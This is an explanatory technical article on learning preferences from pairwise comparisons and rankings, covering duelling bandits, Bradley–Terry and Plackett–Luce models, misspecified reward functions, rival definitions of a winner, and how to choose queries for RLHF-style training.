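# Asking people to compare or rank when the reward function may be wrong: duelling bandits and uncertainty-driven querying

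## Learning from comparisons, and what a misspecified reward function is

Learning from comparisons is a group of machine-learning methods in which a program, the learner, works out what people want by asking them which of two options is better. Search researchers have used such methods to choose between ranking formulas, roboticists to teach robots how to move, and developers of large language models to train chatbots to give replies that people like. The method used for chatbots is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

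Every answer takes up a person's time, so much of the research concerns which options to show next. One approach, uncertainty-driven querying, fits a model of what people value and asks the question whose answer is most uncertain under that model. Another, duelling bandits, records which options win and directs more comparisons to options that may be the best. Uncertainty-driven querying depends heavily on the model having the right form, and often nobody knows whether it does.

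### Why people compare instead of scoring

Asking people to score options instead of comparing them works badly when quality has no natural unit. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, gives the taste of food and the quality of a page of search results as examples. People can reliably say that one dish tastes better than another, but they have no agreed scale for tastiness.

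People also use the same scale differently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that scales vary substantially between participants even after careful training, and sometimes within one participant from one day to the next. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores from 10% to 81%. Their rankings agreed modestly better with the group's consensus when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87). Personal habits still differed in the comparisons, where some annotators never declared a tie and one did so in a quarter of cases.

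In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this more directly. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to score or to compare. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. When workers judged distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for those derived from scores. The gap was smaller for advertising taglines, at 29% against 31%, though these have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Comparing was also faster than scoring in all seven tasks.

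However, a comparison yields at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues' analysis therefore favours comparisons only when their noise is low enough to make up for the coarser answer. They suggest first measuring the noise in both comparisons and scores on a few items with known answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that judging two candidate replies is often much easier than writing an ideal one, which is a further practical reason to use comparisons for language models.

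### The query loop

The learner works in rounds. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) describes a version in which the learner sees a context, picks two options, observes which one won, and updates its estimates before the next round. The context is whatever the learner sees before it picks, such as a user's search query or the prompt typed into a chatbot. A policy is a rule that maps each context to an option. One question with two options is a comparison, or duel. Some systems show three or more options and ask for an order or for the best one, which gives ranking feedback.

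Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, run this loop on a language model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the algorithm generates two responses and receives a choice between them. After every batch of 64 prompts, it adjusts both the language model and a separate model of what raters like. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a conventional system trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. Better questions account for only part of that gain, since the algorithm also updates continuously and changes the training rule. The choices came from a larger model, trained on human feedback, that simulated a human rater.

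### Reward function, link function and Bradley–Terry formula

To update after an answer, the learner needs some account of how answers come about. The usual account starts from a reward function, r(x, y), which gives every option y in every context x a number. Nobody observes these numbers. A link function then converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. The most common choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and with it comes the Bradley–Terry model:

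P(y beats y′ in context x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Suppose one reply has reward 3 and another has reward 2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the better reply wins 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

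Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. Often the learner considers only linear functions, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an option's measurable features. The fit is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. In a language model, the features are numbers inside the network, and the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA has 4,096 such features.

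A reward function is useful because it leaves the learner with less to estimate. Without one, the learner has to estimate a win-rate table with a separate probability for every pair of options, which means 4,950 probabilities for 100 options. Under Bradley–Terry, 99 reward differences determine the whole table, and if the reward is computed from the options' features, the learner can also predict results for options that nobody has compared.

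### What active querying is for, and regret

Active querying means using earlier answers to decide what to ask next. Random querying, the natural baseline, draws comparisons from a fixed distribution regardless of earlier answers. *AERO* (2026) describes active querying for language models as selecting the prompts or response pairs that yield the most information per question.

Learning preferences accurately can conflict with making good decisions now, and Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treats them as separate aims. A laboratory that pays annotators mostly wants an accurate model from few answers, and having an annotator read two terrible replies costs no more than having them read two good ones. A search engine that experiments on its own customers also needs to make good decisions while it learns, because every poor page of results goes to someone who wanted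 a good one.

Regret measures that second kind of cost: the total loss from showing options worse than a benchmark while learning. In the definition that Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, call commonly used, the benchmark is a single best option, a*. Each option's gap is the probability that a* would beat it, minus one half. The regret of a round is the average gap of the two options shown:

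regret in one round = ½ [P(a* beats a) − ½] + ½ [P(a* beats b) − ½]

If a* would beat the first option 60% of the time and the second 80% of the time, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, and the regret for the round is their average, 0.2. Strong regret counts only the larger gap (0.3) and weak regret only the smaller one (0.1), although Yue and colleagues use "strong" for the sum of both gaps. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

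Comparing a* with itself incurs no regret but gives no information, so the learner has to incur some regret to find out which option a* is. Yue and colleagues point out that the most efficient methods for finding the best option when all comparisons count equally do poorly on regret, because they compare options far from the top too often. The definition of regret also assumes that a best option exists, which is not always true.

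### Where duelling bandits came from

In a classical bandit problem, named after the slot machine, the learner pulls one arm at a time and sees a numerical payoff. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, replaced the payoff with the result of a duel, a comparison between two arms. Their application was web search, where clicks are plentiful but hard to read as scores, since users tend to click on higher-ranked results whether or not they are relevant. Earlier experiments had turned each search into a comparison by interleaving the results of two ranking formulas in one list and checking which formula's results attracted the clicks.

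Their algorithm keeps a current ranking formula, tries a version altered slightly in a random direction, and moves in that direction if the altered version wins. They proved that its regret is sublinear and tested the algorithm with simulated users built from a real search dataset.

The proof assumes a hidden value function and a link function, so duelling bandits also began with a reward function, although the algorithm never estimates one. Yue and colleagues needed only a fixed order of the options from best to worst and win rates that vary regularly along it. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) then dropped the assumption of a fixed order as well.

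### Realizable and misspecified

Any learner that fits a function searches within a class of candidates, such as all linear reward functions of ten features. Saha and Krishnamurthy call the problem realizable when the class contains the true preference function. Otherwise, the class is misspecified. For the same preferences, a linear class may be misspecified while a more flexible one is not, and some preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model under any reward function.

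Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when each option can be given a positive number such that the odds of one option beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, the model does not hold.

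With enough data, a realizable model recovers the true preferences on the pairs that people compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a misspecified model instead converges to the nearest available fit, with distance averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair came up. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If people see all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If they see only the first two pairs, the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. Collecting more answers to the same questions would not change the fitted model, but asking different questions would. This matters a good deal for active querying because it chooses which questions to ask.

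Experiments with simulated raters can hide the problem. Asghari and colleagues used a simulator that draws its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the learner's link function was guaranteed to be correct.

### How a reward function can be wrong

The faults fall roughly into five kinds, and one dataset can have several of them.

- The class may lack a feature that people care about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who wants a robot to carry cups close to the table, while distance to the table is not among the things the robot can represent.
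- It may ignore interactions. A weighted sum gives each feature a fixed worth, but a reader may enjoy jokes in small talk and dislike them in medical advice. Linear rewards remain in use: *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adopts one for robots, over a given set of candidate features.
- The link function may be wrong. A common alternative to the logistic adds bell-curve noise to each option's quality. If both links give 73% at a gap of 1, they still nearly agree at a gap of 2, but at a gap of 5 the worse option wins about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic and once in 1,000 under the alternative.
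- Preferences may run in a circle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four responses of which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% and c beats b 64%, so no assignment of rewards can put them in order. On the paper's log-odds measure the true preferences favour responses a and b over c and d, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives a and b the lower average. This proves that such a reversal can happen, and leaves open how often it does.
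- The data may pool people who disagree. In an example from the Stanford course, one group ranks pizzas pepperoni, mushroom, Hawaiian; a second ranks them mushroom, Hawaiian, pepperoni; a third Hawaiian, pepperoni, mushroom. With groups of equal size, each pizza beats the next by two to one, in a circle, although every voter is consistent.

Pooling annotators can also cause errors when the pooled preferences don't form a circle. Suppose half the annotators always pick the better option and the other half toss a coin. The better option then wins 75% of the time in every pair, however large the difference in quality. But if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time.

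Tracking uncertainty does not by itself reveal any of these faults. Bobu and colleagues, who worked with demonstrations and physical corrections instead of comparisons, explain that this is because the usual methods treat each human input as evidence about which candidate function is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

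## Deciding what counts as best when no reward function fits

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best option is the one with the highest reward, which beats every other option more than half the time and also has the highest average win rate. When the model fails, different options may meet these two criteria, so someone has to decide which one the learner should look for. Busa-Fekete and colleagues treat this decision as part of stating the problem. Win rates alone do not determine how they should be turned into a ranking, so that rule has to be chosen separately.

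### Four kinds of winner

Let p(a, b) be the probability that option a beats option b, and let K be the number of options. Work on duelling bandits mostly uses four definitions of a winner.

- A Condorcet winner is an option a with p(a, b) > ½ for every other option b. There is never more than one, and there may be none.
- A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of others. Its Copeland score is the number of options b for which p(a, b) > ½.
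- A Borda winner is an option with the highest average chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from the others: Borda(a) = [sum of p(a, b) over all b ≠ a] / (K − 1).
- A von Neumann winner is a random mixture that plays each option a with some probability w(a) and wins at least half the time against every option: [sum of w(a) p(a, b) over all a] ≥ ½ for every b, with p(a, a) = ½.

The Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners come from voting theory. Dudík and colleagues brought the von Neumann winner into duelling bandits from game theory. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only Copeland winner, and the only von Neumann winner is the strategy that picks it with probability 1, but it need not be the Borda winner. In the table below, each row gives the chance that the option on the left wins.

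| | against A | against B | against C | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 2 | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 1 | 0.65 |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 0 | 0.25 |

A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both rivals. B has the higher Borda score because it beats C so heavily. A Bradley–Terry reward can't produce these win rates, because under that model A would have to beat C about 93% of the time.

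The two targets also require different comparisons. The learner can establish that A is the Condorcet winner by comparing it with B and with C, without comparing B with C. It must also estimate how often B beats C to find the Borda winner, because B has the highest Borda score only if that rate is above 80%.

### An ordinary reward fit chooses the Borda winner

Developers who train a reward model rarely choose a target explicitly, but their training method can imply one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied preference data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the model isn't given, such as who the annotator is. They proved that if the learner draws pairs uniformly at random, collects unlimited answers and fits one Bradley–Terry reward to all of them, that reward ranks the options in exactly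 the order of their Borda scores.

The proof rests on the condition for the best fit. At the best fit, no small change to any option's reward improves the match with the data, and for each option a this gives

sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all b ≠ a = sum of p(a, b) over all b ≠ a

The left side adds up the win rates the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the true ones. The model cannot match the win rate for every pair, so it matches each option's average. In a Bradley–Terry model, a higher reward always goes with a higher average win rate, so the rewards follow the Borda order. Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards, which changes the equation slightly but not the order. For the table above, the fitted reward puts B first and predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, although the true figure is 40%.

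Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this table from a population in which 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. In the same population, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The average values are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A majority therefore prefers A to either alternative, and A has the highest average value, but the fitted reward still ranks B first.

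Forty per cent of people get nothing from A, the majority's choice, and would rather have either of the other options. A developer who wants an answer that few people find worthless may therefore still prefer B. Borda scores also reflect how heavily an option wins, and they rank all the options even when there is no Condorcet winner.

Comparisons do not always contain enough information to identify the option with the highest average value. Suppose option X is worth 0 to everyone, while Y is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. Y's average value is 1. If Y were instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, its average would be −1, but half the population would still choose Y over X. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons. That order does match the Borda order if the unseen differences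 make each option's value vary independently around its average, with the same distribution for every option.

Their practical example is a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The comparisons record this preference, but not how much the grant matters to the minority. Switching to another of the four targets would not help, because with only two options the majority's choice wins under all of them.

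Borda scores also give people a reason to misreport. In the population above, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. If some of them, making up slightly more than a tenth of all people, claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C would drop below 80% and A would come first.

Real training data can contain hidden context too. In one public dataset, raters judged half the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful reply higher for 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for the model trained on both halves.

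Whether a fitted Bradley–Terry ranking matches the Borda ranking depends on the fitting method and on which pairs people see. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that the two rankings can differ once the win rates depart from the Bradley–Terry model by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of options.

### Copies of an option can change the winner

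A Borda score depends on which opponents happen to be in the pool. If someone adds one exact copy of B to the table, A and B draw level at 0.60. With two copies, A takes the lead. Its score stays at 0.60, because it beats every version of B, and C, 60% of the time. B now also faces two copies of itself and wins half of those comparisons:

Borda(B) = (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.575

Nobody's preferences have changed. Adding a copy of C would have had the opposite effect, raising B's score to 0.73 and leaving A's unchanged. Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies like these cannot change the result, and the Borda rule does not meet this condition.

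Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard way of fitting a reward function has the same weakness, even when the copies are only approximate. In a case study, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The fitted reward was highest for descriptions of romance, but after they added near-copies to the dataset, it was highest for descriptions of art. When they gave less weight to descriptions that closely resembled others, the near-copies made little difference to the rewards. They built the case to illustrate the problem and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

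How much the clone objection matters depends on what the pool represents. If the pool contains a chatbot's actual replies, in the proportions it gives them, then the average win rate against the pool is meaningful, and repeated replies should count repeatedly. The average doesn't have that meaning if the pool is an accident of data collection.

Copeland scores are also sensitive to copies. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each scores 1. Adding a copy of A raises C's score to 2, because C beats both versions, and leaves the others at 1. Dudík and colleagues give a larger example and consider this sensitivity a major drawback.

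Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) chose the Copeland winner as their target in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*. It always exists, is a single option, and coincides with the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. But the Copeland score ignores margins, so a 51% win rate counts as much as a 99% win rate. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a tiny change in a win rate near 50% can therefore reorder the options, and that the number of comparisons needed to settle the order can grow without limit. The Borda order has a similar problem when two scores are nearly equal. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe versions of both rules that ignore differences below a chosen threshold.

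### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. There is no Condorcet winner. All three options tie on Copeland score, and A and B tie on Borda score at 0.55. Whichever single option the learner picks, most people would prefer one of the others.

The von Neumann winner plays A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/3. Its chance of winning against each option is:

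- against A: 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.5
- against B: 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.5
- against C: 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5

When three options beat each other in a circle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B's win rate against C is 30 percentage points above half, so A gets three of the six shares of probability. A's win rate against B is 20 points above half, so C gets two shares, and C's win rate against A is 10 points above half, so B gets one.

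A mixture of this kind exists for every win-rate table. To see why, suppose two players each choose an option, possibly at random, and a person then compares the two. Let v be the highest chance of winning that the first player can guarantee herself. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, her opponent has a single mixture that holds her to v, whatever she does. If v were below 50%, his mixture would win more than half the time against everything, including itself. But any mixture wins exactly half the time against itself, so v must be at least 50%, and the first player's best mixture is a von Neumann winner.

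The argument's only assumption about the preferences is that p(a, b) and p(b, a) add up to 1. It also holds when options are copied, since a copy of A would share A's probability.

The von Neumann winner can leave out an option that looks strong by other standards. Dudík and colleagues construct a table of five options in which one beats three of its four rivals and has the highest Borda score. The von Neumann winner gives that option zero probability and mixes three others equally. This mixture beats the excluded option about 52% of the time.

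If majority preferences form a circle, no reward function can agree with all of them, whatever the link function. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties or circles, some reward function agrees with every majority preference. The earlier table has neither, so rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would match the majority's order, although the Bradley–Terry fit does not produce that order. There can still be a Condorcet winner when there is a circle, because an option outside the circle may beat every option in it.

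### How often a Condorcet winner is missing

Zoghi and colleagues warn that an algorithm that waits for a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision if there isn't one. How often this happens seems to vary a lot between applications.

Dudík and colleagues took 136 simple web-search ranking formulas from a public dataset and simulated users clicking on interleaved results. They then drew random sets of formulas and checked each set for a Condorcet winner. The chance that a set had one fell rapidly as the sets got larger. Zoghi and colleagues found the same with 10,000 random sets of each size, using win rates estimated from 400,000 simulated comparisons per pair.

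Both experiments simulated people who want general information on a broad topic and keep reading after they find a good page. Zoghi and colleagues also tried simulated users who look for one particular page, and idealised users who examine every result. With either of these, the full set of 136 formulas had a Condorcet winner. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* argues that the broad-topic user is more realistic than the idealised one, but no real users took part in the experiments.

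Text generation is a counterexample. *Active Evaluation* (2022) tests duelling-bandit algorithms on comparisons between text-generation systems, and reports that in every task and dataset it used, one system beat all the others.

Liu, Long and colleagues study individual replies to a prompt using a theoretical model in which each annotator ranks all the replies at random, with better replies more likely to rank high. With three annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of replies, so it halves when the number of replies quadruples. With larger panels, the chance falls faster, and a preference cycle somewhere among the replies becomes almost certain.

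This depends on the panel staying the same size while the list of replies grows. The random rankings come from a formula whose pairwise win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If one reply is better than the rest and enough annotators rank a fixed list, that reply will almost certainly be the Condorcet winner. The circular preferences in the model therefore come largely from the small number of annotators, and we can infer little from the theorem about how often a large population's preferences are circular.

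The choice of target can change which option counts as best. For the search data, Zoghi and colleagues report that the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51% of their sampled tables. The von Neumann winner gave some probability to a Copeland winner in 99.9% of the tables.

### Whether a randomised answer is acceptable

Many people would dislike a randomised answer. Someone who asks the same question twice may get two different replies. In the circular example, a third of users receive C, although people prefer B to C 80% of the time. Such randomness may be tolerable for restaurant suggestions, but someone asking whether they qualify for a benefit expects the same answer as anyone else in their position.

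In practice the mixtures contain few options. Dudík and colleagues computed von Neumann winners for more than a million tables sampled from the search data. The vast majority used either one option or three, and none used more than five. Chatbots also commonly pick their words partly at random, so their users are used to some variation between replies.

Liu, Long and colleagues see the randomness as an advantage. A chatbot that always gives the reply with the highest reward ignores everyone who would have preferred another, which matters most for questions of opinion. A mixture gives several views a share of the replies. The researchers also proved that, when there are no ties, the von Neumann winner is a single reply exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and otherwise mixes at least three replies.

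This protects minorities less than it may seem to. A reply that beats every other by 51% to 49% is a Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on that reply. In the earlier table, all the probability goes to A, which is worth nothing to 40% of people. When the probability is split among several replies, each person's reply is drawn at random, so the people who receive a minority's favourite are not necessarily the people who wanted it.

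Knowing more about each person can make randomising unnecessary. If the learner in the Stanford pizza example could observe which group a customer belonged to, it could serve each group its favourite. Dudík and colleagues extend the von Neumann winner to use such information, called context, by mixing whole policies instead of single options.

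## Choosing the question: a pair, the best of several, or a ranking

The simplest question is which of two options a person prefers. The person could instead pick the best of four chatbot replies, or rank all four. These answers can be more informative, but they take people longer, and learning from them requires more assumptions about how people choose from a list.

### How much each answer can tell

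If a question has N possible answers, one answer carries at most log₂(N) bits of information. The table shows this limit for questions about four options, along with the number of pairwise orders that each answer implies.

| Question | Possible answers | Information, at most | Pairwise orders implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two is better? | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Which of the four is best? | 4 | 2 bits | 3 |
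| Which are the best two, in order? | 12 | 3.6 bits | 5 |
| What is the order of all four? | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 |

Listing the top m of k options in order determines the order of m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs, according to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019).

A full ranking of four items orders all six pairs but carries less than six bits, because some of the orders follow from others. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Six separate comparisons could come out in 64 ways, 40 of which contain a circle. A person whose own preferences run in a circle cannot show this in a ranking, but circles can still appear when several people's rankings are pooled, as in the pizza example.

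These bit counts are upper limits on what the learner can find out from an answer. If someone orders four replies at random, all 24 rankings are equally likely, and the learner finds out nothing about what that person prefers.

### The Plackett–Luce model

To learn from longer lists, researchers usually extend the Bradley–Terry model. The extension is the Plackett–Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. It gives the chance that a person picks option a from a set S as

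P(a from S) = e^(r(a)) / [sum of e^(r(b)) over all b in S]

The model treats a ranking as a series of best-of choices. The person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the probability of the ranking. For example, suppose A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. A person picks A first 67% of the time and then picks B over C 73% of the time, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of about 49%.

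*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses the Plackett–Luce formula for rankings of several replies to one prompt, and notes that it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two options.

The model assumes that people's choice between two options does not depend on what else is on the list. In the example, people are 2.7 times as likely to pick A as B, whether or not C is present. This is a strong assumption, which *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) traces to Luce's choice axiom. Economists call it independence of irrelevant alternatives.

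### Splitting a ranking into pairs

The learner can also split each ranking into pairs and fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, instead of fitting Plackett–Luce directly. Researchers call this rank-breaking. The ranking B, A, C becomes three comparisons: B beats A, B beats C, and A beats C. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training simulated robots with preferences from a vision-language model, notes that splitting keeps the data but loses the joint structure of the ranking.

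An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as answers accumulate. When people follow Plackett–Luce, splitting answers into pairs gives consistent estimates as long as each pair records which of two options the person picked while both were still available. Every pair in a full ranking meets this condition, as does each pairing of a best-of question's winner with one of the losers. To estimate how often A beats B, the learner takes the questions where both were offered and one of them won, and calculates A's share of those wins. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) uses estimates of this kind, which remain valid when the learner chooses each list based on earlier answers.

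Other partial answers can violate the condition. Suppose people rank A, B and C as in the example above but report only which option came last. If the learner splits each answer into two pairs, A will appear to beat B 82% of the time, when the true rate is 73%, and more answers will not correct the error. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that the common practice of splitting partial rankings into every available pair, with equal weights, can be inconsistent. Its alternative relies on "separators", options whose position divides the others into those above and those below.

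Even when splitting a ranking into pairs gives consistent estimates, the pairs are not independent. If four options are equally good, a full ranking provides about as much Fisher information (the standard measure of how precisely data determine a model) about their rewards as 3.8 separate comparisons. A learner that counts the ranking as six comparisons will be too confident, which matters when it uses its uncertainty to choose queries. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) avoids the problem by splitting rankings so that no option appears in more than one pair. Under Plackett–Luce, such pairs are independent, but a ranking of four options yields only two of them.

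### What longer answers gain

In theory, when the goal is to find the best option, a choice from twenty options teaches the learner no more than a choice from two. In *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, Saha and Gopalan (2019) studied a learner that may show up to k of n options in each round and sees only the winner. They proved that the achievable regret after T rounds grows in proportion to n ln T, whatever k is. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) reports that the number of questions needed to find a nearly best option also does not fall as k grows.

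The reason is that a good option is less likely to win a single choice against many rivals than against one. The same limit appears in the Fisher information. When all the options are equally good, naming the best of four gives as much information as 1.5 separate pairwise comparisons. Naming the best of a hundred gives as much as just under two, and that information is spread over a hundred options.

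If people list their top m options in order, the best achievable regret falls by a factor of m because, as Saha and Gopalan explain, the list carries about m times as much information as a single winner. Their algorithm breaks each list into pairwise comparisons and never needs to show more than m + 1 options at a time. However, regret here is measured over rounds, and ordering five options in a round takes more work than picking a winner.

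### Lists when the options change

*Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) adds contexts, so the learner receives a new set of options in each round, such as the products on offer to a particular shopper. Each option has d features. The learner shows q of the options, and the person chooses according to Plackett–Luce with a linear reward function. The regret for the round is the reward of the best available option minus the average reward of those shown. Saha defines the problem for answers that list the top few options in order, but proves the results for answers that name only the winner.

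The main result is again that larger lists do not help in the worst case. For any q, there are problems on which every algorithm has regret of at least the order of √(dT). Saha gives two algorithms for pairs:

- Maximum-Informative-Pair begins with random pairs and fits the reward function. In each later round, it drops the options that some other option clearly beats. From the rest, it picks the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. Its regret is at most of the order of d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.
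- Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel works through stages that demand more and more accuracy, and drops weak options along the way. Once its estimates are accurate enough, it shows the option with the highest estimated reward and that option's strongest challenger. Its regret is at most of the order of √(dT), again ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound.

With 100 features, the second guarantee is about ten times better, although Saha found that the simpler first algorithm often did better in practice. Maximum-Informative-Pair is a form of uncertainty-driven querying that considers only options that may still be the best. This keeps regret down, because the most uncertain pair overall might be two poor options.

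A third algorithm extends the stagewise method to larger lists by splitting each answer into pairs, with almost the same guarantee. Saha suggests that larger lists may still help when the options differ enough in quality, but leaves the analysis to later work. The factor-of-m gain from rankings comes from Saha and Gopalan's simpler setting, in which the options stay the same and each has its own reward.

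In simulations with 10 features and 50 options, both of Saha's pairwise algorithms had lower regret than three earlier ones. They also did better in almost all the tests with non-linear rewards, but Saha replaced the linear fit with a more flexible one for these tests, so they do not show how well a linear learner performs when the true rewards are not linear.

### Choosing which lists to rank

Other work aims for accuracy instead of low regret. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, consider a developer who has many questions, each with k candidate answers, and can afford to have people rank the answers to n of them. Repeats count towards n. The aim is to order the answers to every question correctly, including those that nobody ranked. Their algorithm, Dope, has four steps:

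1. For each question, compute the difference in features between every pair of answers.
2. Give each question a probability of selection, so that the differences cover the feature space as well as possible. The measure of coverage is D-optimality, which the next section explains.
3. Draw n questions with these probabilities and have people rank the answers to each.
4. Fit a linear Plackett–Luce reward to the rankings, and use it to sort the answers to all the questions.

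The probabilities depend only on the features, so the developer can compute them before collecting any answers, and Dope does not change them as answers come in. The researchers proved that maximising coverage also minimises the model's uncertainty about the worst-covered question. They also proved that the design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions, however many there are to choose from.

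Uniform random selection has no such protection. If only one question in 2,000 involves a certain feature, random selection will rarely pick that question, and the learner will have little data on the feature. Dope will pick that question often.

The guarantee limits the sum of squared errors in the estimated reward differences over all pairs in a list. With high probability, this sum is at most of the order of k⁶d²/n for every list. Going from two answers to four makes this limit 64 times larger, even though each ranking contains more information. The formula is poor evidence against long lists, however, because part of the increase comes from adding up more pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues also say that a result they borrowed for the proof may make the limit grow too quickly with k, and they have no lower bound to compare it with.

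One test of Dope used 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset of chatbot answers, with five answers to each question. After 150 rankings, Dope ordered the answers as accurately as the closest competing method did after 500. Another test used 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset, with two answers to each. Dope needed 300 comparisons to match what its closest competitors, including uniform random selection, achieved with 1,000.

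In both tests the researchers fitted a linear Plackett–Luce model to the dataset's real preferences and then drew simulated answers from that model, so the answers were guaranteed to fit Dope's assumptions. The tests also compare ways of choosing lists, so they do not show whether rankings are a better use of annotators' time than pairs.

### Counting seconds as well as questions

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured how long people take to answer. Their learner had to sort words into positive and negative, a simpler task than learning a reward function. They compared three kinds of question: labelling a single word, picking the most positive or most negative of several words and labelling it, and ranking several words and marking where the positive ones end. The learner chose which words to ask about by estimating how much it would learn from the answer.

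The answers came from simulated annotators, which drew each word's score from a distribution with the average and spread of real people's ratings. Participants recruited online provided the answering times. Of the 101 participants, 83 passed all the attention checks for picking and 63 passed all those for ranking. The last column of the table is the number of questions multiplied by the time per question.

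| Question | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Seconds per question | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Pick one of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking cut the number of questions by 85%, but with four words it took slightly longer overall than picking. Both took a little over half as long as labelling.

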